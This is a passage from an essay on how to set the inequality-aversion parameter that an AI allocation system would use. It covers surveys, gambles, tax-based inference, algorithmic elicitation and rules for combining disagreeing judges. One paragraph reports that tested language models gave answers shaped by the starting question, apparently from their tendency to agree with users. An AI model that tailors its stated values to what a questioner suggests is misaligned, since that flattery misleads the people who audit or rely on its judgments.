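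For a service within one country, a national assembly could set the inequality-aversion parameter and developers could supply systems that accept it. Ireland may hold an assembly on a broader question. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on how the country should deal with AI and other digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

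National assemblies can't settle how one system should divide something, such as a limited stock of vaccine, between countries. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues for a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, to control how fast the most advanced AI develops. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. A global assembly could also take up distribution, and it would include people in poor countries whom a national one leaves out. But because it would be independent of governments, no one would enforce its decisions, so its value of ε would apply only where developers or governments had agreed to it.

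## Whether the value can be measured or must be chosen on ethical grounds

The inequality-aversion parameter, ε, would be easier to set if it could be measured. If it is a fact about people's attitudes that researchers can estimate, entering it into a system is a technical task, and it matters little whether the person who does so works for a developer, a ministry or an assembly. If it must be chosen on ethical grounds, that person is making a legislative decision and needs a legislator's authority.

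One argument for measuring the value is that people constantly make distributive choices, and not at random. Suppose a woman would take £5 from one person to give £3 to someone with half the income, but not to give them only £1. If she follows the formula, her ε lies between about 0.7 and 2.3, and more questions would narrow the range. A value estimated from thousands of citizens also has a better democratic claim than one that a few engineers find reasonable. Measurement also spares experts a job they are badly placed to do. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, remark that economists end up acting as moral philosophers when they judge whether a policy improves welfare. Inferring society's values from its actual policies could, in principle, free them from some of those choices.

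Opponents answer that such research measures how much weight people give to the worse-off, which does not settle how much weight the worse-off should get. Researchers also have to decide whose choices count, how to ask, and what to do when answers conflict, and each of these decisions affects the resulting value of ε. On this view, a "measured" ε is still chosen, but nobody has to defend the choice.

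### Asking people directly

Layard and Oparina put the question directly to 2,068 British respondents in August 2025. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how other people in the country rate theirs. The survey then set the importance of moving somebody from 2 to 3 at 100 units, and respondents moved sliders between 0 and 100 to show how important it would be to raise somebody by one point from each higher level. The table compares the median answers with what the formula gives at ε = 0.48, the value that fitted them best.

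| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Formula at ε = 0.48 | 100 | 82 | 72 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 51 | 49 |

The formula fits well at both ends and less well in the middle, where people gave more weight than it predicts. The estimate also depends on the analysis. Fitting the mean response instead of the median gives 0.62. Including the fixed first step lowers the median estimate to 0.39. The analysts left out 353 answers of zero because the calculation uses logarithms, and keeping those answers gives 0.42.

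Whether respondents understood the questions made a much larger difference. Layard and Oparina asked them afterwards whether the questions had made sense, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The last column shows which of the three earlier plans each group's ε would select if the outcomes were levels of life satisfaction: 10, 8 and 1 in plan A; 7, 6 and 3 in plan B; and 4, 4 and 4 in plan C.

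| Did the questions make sense? | Share of respondents | ε | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | −0.10 | A |
| 2 | 13% | 0.36 | A |
| 3 | 20% | 0.43 | A |
| 4 | 19% | 0.68 | B |
| 5 | 27% | 0.61 | A |

A system using this survey would choose plan A at the overall figure of 0.48 and plan B at the second-highest group's 0.68. At 0.61, the figure for people who understood completely, it would choose plan A, but the margin of error is about 0.11 either way and the switch to plan B comes at 0.64. The third person would therefore be left with 1 or 3, depending on which respondents the developer trusted.

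Layard and Oparina think that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality, because people who struggled with the task tended to give every step the same importance. That is plausible, but a convinced utilitarian would give the same answers. Excluding everyone who answered this way would also tilt the sample toward more educated people, since respondents with less education found the questions harder. The decision to exclude them is therefore partly a decision about whose views count.

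The survey also lacks a value needed to compare the three plans. It began at level 2 because only about 1% of British people report a life satisfaction below that. Under plan B, the first two people lose five one-point steps in total compared with plan A, worth 288 units by the median answers. The third person gains the step from 2 to 3, worth 100, and the step from 1 to 2, which the survey didn't ask about. Plan B is better only if that step is worth more than 188. The formula puts it at about 139, but this extends a curve to a level of misery outside the data.

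People's answers also varied with their satisfaction, income and age. Respondents who rated their satisfaction at 10 had an ε of 0.14, compared with 0.57 for those at 3 or 4. Self-interest could explain this, since very satisfied people have nothing to gain from a policy that helps the dissatisfied. But it doesn't explain why households earning £60,000 or more had a higher ε (0.54) than those earning under £20,000 (0.44). Adults under 35 had an ε of 0.55, compared with 0.36 for those aged 55 and over.

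### Gambles, leaky buckets and whole societies

A second British study of life satisfaction, *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025), found much stronger aversion to inequality. The researchers recruited 300 adults and described five lives to them, ranging from that of someone with close friends and a job they love to that of someone always lonely and too ill to work. Participants typically rated these lives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

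Participants then imagined being policymakers. One policy might give everyone the life rated 6, while another would raise most people to 8 and drop the rest to 4. At first, half the population would lose. Each time a participant refused, the share of losers fell, first to a fifth, then a tenth, a hundredth and eventually one in a million. Someone who refuses at one in five and accepts at one in ten treats a loss as about six times as important as an equal gain. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

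When gambles involving death are excluded, the median participant counted a loss 4.0 times as heavily as an equal gain in decisions for society, and 2.2 times as heavily in decisions only for themselves. The figure for society was unrelated to participants' politics. Layard and Oparina compare the two studies by setting the value of moving somebody from 2 to 4 at 100. On that scale, moving somebody from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 12 or 13 in the gamble study, depending on how the answers are combined, and more than 50 in their own. A power mean gives the gamble study's figures when ε is very roughly 1.8 to 3.3, and every value in that range selects plan B.

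Part of this aversion may come from misjudging the odds. According to one published estimate, people treat a chance of one in a million as if it were about two in a thousand. Cooper and colleagues calculated the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as Britain's actual distribution, which has a mean of 7.45. Based on the median choices for society, that level was 5.69, a sacrifice of almost 1.8 points. Correcting for distorted odds cut the sacrifice to at most 0.74. But the correction is contentious because, as they point out, it takes some boldness to say that a statistical model describes voters' preferences better than the voters do. Nobody has measured the distortion for chances below 1% either.

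It is also unclear how much of the 4.0 reflects concern about inequality. If people count a fall from 6 to 4 as 2.2 times as bad for themselves as a rise from 6 to 8 is good, a point of satisfaction is worth more to someone lower on the scale. A utilitarian would take account of that even without caring about inequality. Dividing 4.0 by 2.2 leaves a factor of roughly 1.8 that could reflect concern about inequality. A developer who put the full 4.0 into a system that had already converted satisfaction into utility would count the higher value of those lower points twice, as with the value of money.

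Studies of income show the same split between methods. In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and asked how much could leak before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. Suppose the richer person has $5,000 and the poorer one $1,000. For each dollar taken, at least 45 cents must arrive if ε is 0.5, 20 cents if it is 1, and 4 cents if it is 2. Researchers who ask people about such transfers usually get an ε between 0.1 and 0.5, but when they ask people to choose between a richer, unequal society and a poorer, more equal one, the estimates range from 1 to over 3.

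*Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, by Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, reviews 24 studies containing 435 estimates of ε inferred from choices or policies. Estimates from the same combination of method and data tend to cluster, and real choices gave much the same values as hypothetical ones. This is good evidence that the value can be measured, because random answers would not show these patterns. But the estimates are mostly above 1 in studies of whole income distributions or tax systems, and mostly below 1 in studies where a particular person or country pays.

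Del Campo and colleagues suspect that people dislike imposing a loss on somebody they can identify. A choice between societies still involves a transfer, but no individual visibly pays for it. Some respondents may also choose the more equal society as insurance, in case they or their descendants end up poor, although several studies try to remove that motive. Distance also seems to matter, since people accept more redistribution within their country than abroad. However, one study using the worldwide distribution of income still found values between 2 and 3, which complicates this explanation. Respondents in that study also could not tell who would pay.

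Estimates based on foreign aid require a lot of interpretation. Del Campo and colleagues collected reports of aid that was lost before it reached recipients, including education projects in Zambia that lost 89% to 96% of the money. If a donor gives despite such losses, the share lost implies a value of ε, which came out between 0.52 and 0.74 for the individual donor countries. But donors may not have known how much would go missing.

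| Evidence | Outcome | ε | Plan it would select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of one-point gains, median | Life satisfaction | 0.48 | A |
| Gambles on behalf of society | Life satisfaction | roughly 1.8 to 3.3 | B |
| Transfers between two people | Income | 0.1 to 0.5 | A |
| Choices between societies | Income | 1 to over 3 | B |
| Tax systems | Income | mostly 1 to 2 | B |
| Foreign aid | Income or consumption | below 1 | A or B |

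### Reading values off the tax system

Governments redistribute on a large scale, so some economists prefer to infer ε from what governments do. The inverse-optimum method assumes that the present tax system is the best available by the government's own standards, and works out which welfare weights would make that true. Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, state the underlying condition that, at the optimum, the cost of giving a group one more euro equals the weighted benefit.

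*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) provides figures for the United States. A tax cut worth $1 to people at the bottom costs the government about $1.15, because some of them adjust their earnings to claim larger tax credits. A cut worth $1 to people at the top costs only about $0.65, because they respond by earning more taxable income, which returns some of the revenue. If the government valued a poor person's dollar at more than 1.77 times a rich person's (1.15 ÷ 0.65), it could do more good by taxing the top more and the bottom less. If it valued it at less than that, it should do the reverse. Because the government does neither, under this method its weight is 1.77.

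If the richer person has ten times the income, a weight of 1.77 implies an ε of only 0.25 on income. A utilitarian who thinks a dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer person (an income elasticity of 1) would use a weight of 10. Taken literally, the lower weight implies that American taxes are set as if a poor person's well-being mattered less than a rich person's.

The equal-sacrifice method gets much higher values from the same kind of data. It assumes that governments set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare. If a person on £20,000 pays 10% and a person on £80,000 pays 30%, their sacrifices are equal at an ε of about 2. A flat percentage tax would imply exactly 1, and a more progressive tax implies a higher value. So the same tax schedule can yield quite different values, depending on what researchers assume the government was trying to do. Del Campo and colleagues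 add that the equal-sacrifice principle can conflict with making someone better off at no one else's expense.

The main objection to both methods is that policies can reflect lobbying and mistakes as well as values. Both methods treat a loophole that an industry won by lobbying as evidence that the public cares especially about the industry's owners. If officials set a tax rate too low because they overestimated how much people would cut their work, the methods treat the rate as evidence that officials care less about the poor. Inverse-optimum studies of France and the Netherlands found negative weights for the highest earners, meaning that a gain to them makes society worse off, unless people's work responds little to taxes. Governments may have meant that, but it seems more likely that they misjudged how people would respond.

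Lockwood and Weinzierl developed the objection by examining American taxes from 1979 to 2010. Tax rates on high earners after 1986 were much lower than standard theory recommends, so at least one of three things must be true, each contrary to a common belief: policy doesn't reflect the public's values, people think taxes discourage work far more than the usual estimates suggest, or society gives high earners much more weight than economists assume.

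The implied values were also unstable. The method implies much less weight on high earners before the 1986 tax reform than after it, unless people's beliefs about the costs of taxation changed instead. Unequal growth between 1980 and 2010 cost society the equivalent of 4.3% of all economic growth under the later weights, and about three times as much under the earlier ones.

Surveys give some support to the first explanation. Lockwood and Weinzierl report that most Americans want high earners to pay more, and that only a minority think officials are interested in the average citizen's concerns. But their own survey found that such answers may depend on what information people receive first, so they don't rule out that the tax system reflects public values. Hendren avoids the problem by using the weights mainly to measure what redistribution costs, and says there is no consensus about the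 ethical trade-offs in welfare weights.

A public body that trained an AI system on its own past decisions would face the same difficulty. If a housing office had often given way to the applicants who complained most, anyone who inferred the value from its records would be treating that weakness as a principle.

### Learning the value by machine

Computer scientists have made this kind of inference more systematic. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) asked whether an algorithm could recover a policymaker's power mean from past choices, such as health officials' decisions to open or close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose one option gives two people 3 and 0, and another gives each of them 1. The first scores higher only when ε is below about 0.37. Each choice therefore indicates whether ε is above or below a threshold, and the algorithm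 looks for the value that fits the most choices.

The method needs little data. If each person's weight is already known, the number of choices the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the algorithm must also learn the weights, the number grows slightly faster than the number of people. By the formula in the proof, the algorithm needs about four times as many choices as it would with no errors if the official errs at random a quarter of the time, and 25 times as many if the official errs 40% of the time.

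Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with estimated preferences of 18 people from the food-donation project in Pittsburgh, but they simulated the choices using an exponent p they had picked. The algorithm's predictions improved with more data. Its estimates of p varied more at ε = 2.62, where the score favours the worse-off, than at ε = −0.62, where it favours the better-off. They suggest this is because changing p makes less difference to how well the formula fits when p is negative, as it is at ε = 2.62.

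The test shows that the method can recover a value when one exists, but not that real officials follow a power mean. An algorithm restricted to power means would return an exponent even for the students who wanted a guaranteed income floor, although no exponent represents their view.

Researchers can measure the value faster with a language model, because they can choose each question based on the last answer. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, offered models pairs of outcomes that impose losses on different groups. They picked pairs that would split the remaining candidate values, as in a binary search. Ten halvings narrow a range about a thousandfold, and their search took at most ten questions on average and never more than 25.

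Their exponent p applies to losses, so p = 1 gives the average loss and an infinite p counts only the largest. The conversion p = 1 − ε does not hold here, because it would turn p = 2, which gives extra weight to the heaviest losses, into ε = −1, which favours the better-off.

The answers depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models (GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Llama 4) came out close to utilitarian when the search started at p = 1, but tended to come out more egalitarian when it started from infinity. None of these models is current, but the result is also a warning about the method. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the first questions suggested a position and the models' later answers stayed consistent with it, perhaps because of the same tendency that makes them agree with users. A search can therefore settle quickly on a precise number that doesn't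 reflect a stable position, and an auditor who used only one starting point wouldn't notice.

### What people choose and what is right

More accurate measurement would not remove the ethical objection. An accurate survey in a society that approved of slavery would have recorded that approval, and a system built on the result would have served the slaveholders. Del Campo and colleagues call it "a heroic assumption" that existing policies show what governments should do. If all those policies are bad, copying the ε they imply only continues them. Del Campo and colleagues still think estimating ε from policies is useful, because some policies emerge from democratic debate and a government may want to treat inequality consistently across its decisions.

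Survey data are easier to defend against the objection than tax data. Layard and Oparina asked people what is important instead of observing how they behave when money is at stake. What is important is a moral question, so the replies are moral judgments, and anyone who sets them aside needs a better source.

The usual alternative is to reason from principles, and Del Campo and colleagues review several. The mildest, the Pigou–Dalton preference for dividing a fixed total more equally, requires only that ε be above 0. Another holds that when less is lost in a transfer, both giver and receiver should end up better off, which requires ε above 1. Under a stronger principle, it is an improvement whenever a rich person gives up some percentage of their consumption and a poor person gains the same percentage. This requires ε above 2, or at least 1 in a weaker version. None of the principles sets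 an upper limit on ε.

Many people who like the percentage principle would reconsider it after seeing an example. If a person with 100 units gives up 20 and a person with 10 gains 2, the total falls by 18. At ε = 1 the score falls slightly, from 31.6 to 31.0, while at ε = 2 it rises from 18.2 to 20.9. People who reconsider the principle because of these figures are testing it against their judgment of a particular case, which is the kind of judgment that surveys collect. Philosophers have more time to think and can revise their views, but they have no separate way to find the right ε.

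Researchers also cannot measure ε without taking ethical positions, so they partly choose the value they report. Layard and Oparina say they focus on the median answer "for ethical and political reasons". Cooper and colleagues had to ask whether to correct people's caution as a bias or respect it as a preference, and they conclude that the final choice among their measures needs ethical discussion.

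The evidence is enough for a technician to rule out plan C for income and life satisfaction. Almost all the estimates for these outcomes are above 0 and few exceed 3, while plan C requires an ε above about 4.3. Someone could still defend plan C on Rawls's grounds, but not as what the public wants. Health may be different, given the Dutch median of 5.36. A legislator has to choose between plans A and B, because respectable methods give estimates on both sides of 0.64.

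### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

The most useful study would test several methods on the same people. Respondents could rate one-point gains, accept or refuse leaky transfers, and choose between whole societies, all with life satisfaction as the outcome. Researchers would then show them where their answers conflict and let them revise. If most people settled on one value whichever method came first, it would be much harder to argue that the answer depends on how the question is asked. If they kept different values for different questions, or ended up wherever they had started, as the language models did, there would be no single value to measure.

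Teaching the 21% of respondents who made no sense of the British questions would help analysts interpret their answers. If their ε rose from −0.10 to around 0.6 after an hour's explanation, their flat answers came from confusion. If it stayed near 0, some of them probably meant that everyone's gains count equally, and analysts should stop treating their answers as noise. The same study could ask about the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, which decide cases like the three plans.

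Researchers should also check whether an estimate predicts people's other choices. Someone whose slider answers imply an ε of 0.48 should choose plan A over plan B when shown both. If many such people chose B, their ε would only describe how they use sliders, and it should not guide a system that allocates anything. For tax data, Lockwood and Weinzierl want better evidence on what people believe redistribution costs, because without it nobody can separate a government's values from its mistakes. For language models, the obvious check is to repeat each search from several starting points with the questions reworded, and to report a value only if it stays the same.

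Some disagreement would remain even if the measurements were sound. Suppose that people, after reflection, still used an ε of 0.4 when an identifiable person loses and 1.5 when comparing whole societies. Both values could be accurate. A housing system moves a particular tenant down the list each time it moves another up, but over a year it also produces a distribution of waiting times across a city. Researchers could ask the public which value such a system should use, but somebody would still have to decide whether the answer was binding.

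## How to combine people's disagreement about the value

Any process that consults more than one person, such as a survey, vote or assembly, needs a rule for combining their answers into one. Suppose three judges must set ε for a system that will choose among the plans from earlier: A (10, 8, 1), B (7, 6, 3) and C (4, 4, 4). Dana wants ε = 0, Eli wants 0.5, and Fay wants max-min, where ε is infinite. None of the plans affects the judges, so they disagree only about ethics.

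| Way of merging the answers | Merged ε | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 | A |
| Plain mean | infinite | C |
| Mean on the scale 1/(1 + ε) | 0.8 | B |
| Mean on the scale 1/(1 + ε)² | 0.44 | A |

On the scale 1/(1 + ε), the three answers become 1, 0.67 and 0. Their average is 0.56, which corresponds to an ε of 0.8. On the square of that scale, the answers become 1, 0.44 and 0, and their average corresponds to an ε of 0.44. Whoever picks the scale can therefore get any of the three plans without any judge changing their opinion.

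A plain mean also lets one extreme answer decide for everyone. If 99 people want 0.5 and one says 400, the mean is about 4.5 and the system chooses plan C. A scale with two fixed ends, such as 1/(1 + ε), limits this, but people can still gain by exaggerating. Eli prefers plan A, but averaging on that scale leads to plan B. If he claims to want 0, the average becomes exactly 0.5 and the system chooses plan A.

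The median depends only on the order of people's answers, which is the same on every scale. An answer of 400 therefore has no more influence than an answer of 0.6. With an even number of people there are two middle answers, so the group needs a tie-break, such as always taking the lower one.

### When misreporting doesn't pay

The case for the median assumes that people's preferences over ε are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite value and, on either side of it, likes values less the further away they are. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, recounts that Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, for an odd number of such people, the median of their favourites beats any other value in a majority vote and nobody can gain by misreporting. For example, Fay's answer is above the median of 0.5. Any other answer above 0.5 would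 leave the result unchanged, and an answer below 0.5 could only move it further from what she wants.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules with this property that ask judges only for their favourite value, treat all judges alike and never choose a value when everyone would prefer another. Each rule takes the median of the judges' answers together with some fixed ballots, one fewer than the number of judges. Three judges therefore need two fixed ballots. Placing one at 0 and the other at max-min gives the ordinary median of the judges' answers. Placing both at 0 gives the lowest answer, and placing both at max-min gives the highest. Placing both at 1 makes 1 the default, and the result differs from it only if all three answers are on the same side of 1.

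Averages are not on Moulin's list, whatever the scale, so people can sometimes gain by misreporting under any of them.

With the three original plans, the judges' preferences are close enough to single-peaked. Judges are indifferent between values of ε that lead to the same plan, but their preferences never rise again after falling. Other plans can break this pattern. Suppose the system must choose between plan X, which gives three people 2, 2 and 30, and plan Y, which gives them 1.9, 15 and 15. Suppose also that Gus, who wants ε = 1, has replaced Eli.

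- Dana prefers X, because its total is 34 against 31.9.
- Fay prefers X, because its worst-off person gets 2 instead of 1.9.
- Gus prefers Y, because its geometric mean is 7.5 against 4.9.

The median of their answers is 1, so the system chooses Y, although two of the three judges prefer X. Dana could get X by pretending to favour max-min. She likes the result at ε = 0, dislikes it at 1, and likes it again at very high values, so her preferences over ε have two peaks. This can't happen when a pair of plans affects only two people, because the ranking of the plans then switches at most once as ε rises.

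Self-interest can produce the same pattern. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) contrasts a school or hospital, which people want near a favourite spot, with a prison, which they may want far away in either direction. If plan B's outcomes went to the same three people in the order 3, 7 and 6, its score under every power mean would stay the same. But as ε rose, the first person would get 10, then 3, then 4, and so would like the middle values of ε least.

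A group would also have difficulty voting on several numbers at once, such as ε and the zero point of the scale, because, as Moulin noted, the idea of a single peak does not carry over directly to two dimensions. People who want a guaranteed floor, as most of the students in the earlier experiments did, may have no favourite ε to report.

### A majority with something to gain

Now suppose the three people affected by the plans each vote in their own interest. Two give low answers and one gives a high answer, so the median is low and selects plan A, as a direct vote between the plans would. The third person's answer would carry no more weight even if plan A gave them nothing, because the median doesn't account for how much anyone stands to lose.

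The median can also be unstable when opinion is polarised. If 51 people want ε = 0 and 49 want ε = 5, the median is 0 and the system chooses plan A. If two people switch from 0 to 5, the median jumps to 5 and the system chooses plan C. Averaging on the 1/(1 + ε) scale and converting back would only move ε from 0.69 to 0.74, and the system would choose plan B both times.

Moulin's fixed ballots offer some protection against self-interested voting. With two of them at 1, the self-interested vote gives a median of 1 and selects plan B, and still nobody can gain by lying. Only a unanimous group could move that default, which would be far too rigid for a large population, but the ballots can be spread out. For 100 voters, an organiser could put 33 ballots at 0, 33 at 1 and 33 at max-min. The value would then stay at 1 unless at least 67 people wanted it lower or at least 67 wanted it higher. This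 seems a better rule than the plain median when voters know which plan will benefit them, although whoever places the fixed ballots chooses the default.

### Scoring the plans under every view

Instead of merging the values of ε, a group can score every plan under each judge's value and then merge the scores.

| Judge | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (ε = 0) | 6.33 | 5.33 | 4 |
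| Eli (ε = 0.5) | 5.43 | 5.18 | 4 |
| Fay (max-min) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A simple average of these scores selects plan B, but it gives the judges unequal influence. Fay's scores span 3 points, while Dana's span 2.33 and Eli's only 1.43, so Fay counts for most by an accident of arithmetic. One remedy is to normalise the scores, so that each judge gives 1 to their best plan and 0 to their worst. If Wᵢ(x) is judge i's score for plan x, the normalised score is

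Nᵢ(x) = (Wᵢ(x) − i's lowest score) / (i's highest score − i's lowest score).

The group can combine these scores in several ways.

| Rule | Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalised score (highest wins) | (N₁ + N₂ + N₃) / 3 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Largest regret (lowest wins) | the largest value of (i's highest score − Wᵢ(x)) | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Bargaining (highest wins) | N₁ × N₂ × N₃ | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

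All three rules select plan B, though the average does so narrowly. The average's choice can also change when somebody adds a plan that nobody wants. Plan D gives the three people 9, 8 and 0, so it is worse than plan A for two of them and better for none. Adding it lowers the bottom of Fay's scale from 1 to 0, which raises plan A's score on that scale. Plan A's average rises to 0.75 and plan B's to 0.72, so the average now selects plan A. A developer who draws up the list of plans could exploit this.

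Philosophers use a similar formula to decide what to do when they don't know which ethical theory is right, a problem called moral uncertainty. Each theory gets a probability cᵢ, and the best option has the highest total of cᵢ × Nᵢ(x). If the three judges' views get equal probabilities, this total equals the average above. But the probabilities should reflect how likely each view is to be right, which need not match how many people hold it. If the probability of the max-min view fell from one third to below about 31%, with the others sharing the rest equally, the choice would change from plan B to plan A, and few people could defend such a small difference in confidence.

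Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) briefly review the philosophical dispute in *Intuitions of Compromise*. Some philosophers add up scores in this way, while others favour something like an agreement between the theories. Critics of adding object that a theory with very high stakes can dominate the result even when few people believe it. Normalising the scores limits that effect but causes the problem with plan D.

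The regret rule measures how far each plan falls short of each judge's best plan, and chooses the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) discusses this rule and max-min as alternatives to adding up people's welfare. Max-min, applied to the judges' scores, would choose the plan whose lowest score is highest, which is plan C. Since a plan's power mean never rises with ε, the judge with the highest ε would always decide. The regret rule, by contrast, gives weight to the judges with both the lowest and the highest ε. Including plan D makes no difference to the regret rule either, because no judge considers it best.

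Bargaining means choosing what the judges would agree to. In John Nash's version, they maximise the product of their gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. The table is based on the assumption that each judge would then be stuck with their least favourite plan, but in practice the same default would apply to everyone. If the default is plan A, Dana and Eli already have what they want and will refuse to change it. If it is plan C, Fay will refuse. Bargaining between people with such firm views may therefore just leave the developer's default in place.

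### Economists and the discount rate

Economists have argued for decades about how to combine differing views on the discount rate for future benefits. Like ε, the rate is partly an ethical choice, and it can determine which policy an analysis recommends. Manski recalls that in 2007 Nicholas Stern used a low rate and called for rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, while William Nordhaus used a higher rate and recommended slow, moderate cuts. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) cites answers about the rate with a mean of 3.96% and a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points.

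The choice of scale matters as much here as it does for ε. Suppose one economist wants a discount rate of 1% a year and another wants 7%. With continuous discounting, £100 in a hundred years is worth £36.79 today to the first and £0.09 to the second. Averaging those two values gives £18.44. Averaging the two rates gives 4%, at which the £100 is worth £1.83, about a tenth as much. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) observes that discount factors multiply over time, which is a reason to take their geometric mean. That also gives £1.83. The paper traces the debate to Martin Weitzman, whose 2001 solution implies that a group should discount the distant future at a lower rate than the near future.

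A falling rate also makes choices inconsistent over time, even though each of the two economists alone would be consistent. If they average their values, they should prefer £102 in 51 years to £100 in 50 years, because the more patient one has most of the influence over such distant sums. But if they average again when the fiftieth year arrives, they should prefer £100 at once to £102 a year later. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) finds this inconsistency even with simple averaging, in a model of a firm that sets dividends for shareholders with different rates.

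Averaging welfare scores can make the choice between two options depend on the outcome of someone whom neither option affects, even though no individual judge's choice does. Suppose Dana (ε = 0) and Gus (ε = 1) average their scores for two options that leave a third person's outcome unchanged. The first option gives the other two people 8 and 2, and the second gives them 5 and 4. Dana always prefers the first and Gus always prefers the second, whatever the third person has. But their average favours the first option if the third person has 1, and the second if that person has 27. A system using the averaged score might therefore change how it treats two patients because of the health of someone whom the decision doesn't affect. The median avoids this because it gives a single finite ε, provided the two judges have agreed on a tie-break.

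Research on discounting also offers a useful minimum test. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) uses Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique's principle that if every expert thinks one stream of benefits is at least as good as another, the decision maker should agree. Averages of ε can fail the equivalent test. For example, Dana and Fay both prefer plan X to plan Y, but averaging their answers on the 1/(1 + ε) scale gives ε = 1, which selects Y. With an odd number of judges, the ordinary median always passes because it is the sincere view of at least one judge. Adding fixed ballots removes this guarantee, since the median may then be a fixed ballot that matches nobody's view.

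DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied the regret rule to climate policy. Their method has three steps:

1. For each combination of a discount rate and a climate model, find the path of emissions cuts with the lowest total cost.
2. For any other path, calculate how much more it would cost under that combination. This is its regret.
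3. Choose the path whose largest regret, over all the combinations, is smallest.

They used rates from 1% to 7%, roughly the range economists have used in climate studies. Manski argues that the result limits how badly anyone does by their own standard. The main objection, which he also gives, is that the rule ignores how many people hold each view. In the example of £100 in a hundred years, it would approve any project costing less than £18.44, whether economists were evenly split between 1% and 7%, or 99 wanted 7% and one wanted 1%. A rule that averaged the values those hundred economists put on the £100 would approve the project only if it cost less than about £0.46.

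For ε, this means that one supporter of max-min among a thousand utilitarians would move the system from plan A to plan B. That is hard to defend in a public vote, where someone could hold or feign an extreme view. It is easier to defend when a few expert bodies or ethical traditions each submit a considered value and the number of them is arbitrary.

### The compromise people prefer

Moore and colleagues tested how people think different groups' interests should be combined. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a health department had three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and to choose the "best compromise". In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings across the groups, but the second has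 the larger product. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life.

When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, 54% of answers followed the product and 17% followed the sum, compared with 33% each for random guessing. Support for the product rose to between 67% and 76% when people saw charts. It was highest when they saw only a chart showing the sums as areas, although any bias from that chart should have been towards the sum. People also preferred the product to max-min when the two differed.

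This is fairly strong evidence against plain addition as most people's idea of a compromise, but weaker evidence for multiplication, because anyone with an ε above about 0.47 would choose the equal proposal in the example with the $51 cuts. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for an even split. The groups were also receiving money or time, whereas judges who disagree about ε are defending moral views. Someone could want a fair division of money between groups and still think that a bad moral argument should have no influence on the result.

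The choice of rule affects the result more often in some sets of cases than in others. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product gave different results in 17% of cases with randomly drawn outcomes and in 15% of a large collection of everyday moral dilemmas, but in under 1% of a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

### Choosing the rule for choosing

Each of these rules implies an ε for inequality between judges, so the group has to choose that ε in order to combine its views about the system's ε. Averaging the normalised scores applies the utilitarian setting to the judges' satisfaction, and multiplying them applies the Nash setting.

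Sometimes this second choice is easy. Suppose each judge applies their own ε to the three normalised scores. Dana averages them and gets plan B, by 0.69 to 0.67. Eli also gets plan B, by 0.68 to 0.44. Fay compares the lowest scores, which are 0.57 for plan B and 0 for plan A, and gets plan B too. All three methods select the same plan, so the judges can stop there. But if plan D is on the list, Dana's method selects plan A, while Eli's and Fay's still select plan B. The judges would then need a rule for choosing between their rules, and could disagree about that too. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this regress in 1962, in a book on how societies choose constitutions.

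One way to settle which rule to use would be to find a rule that selects itself. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, supposes that people rank rules by the options those rules would select, and then use one of the rules to choose among them. A rule is universally self-selective if it always picks itself, whatever people's preferences and whatever the rival rules. Koray proved that, with three or more options, if a rule treats all the options alike and follows any unanimous choice, it is universally self-selective only if one person always decides the outcome.

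Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example with the Borda count, which awards points by rank. Two of three voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e, and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Option b wins with 9 points to 8 for a. The voters then use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count itself and a dictatorship of the first voter, who would pick a. Two of the three prefer a to b, so the dictatorship wins.

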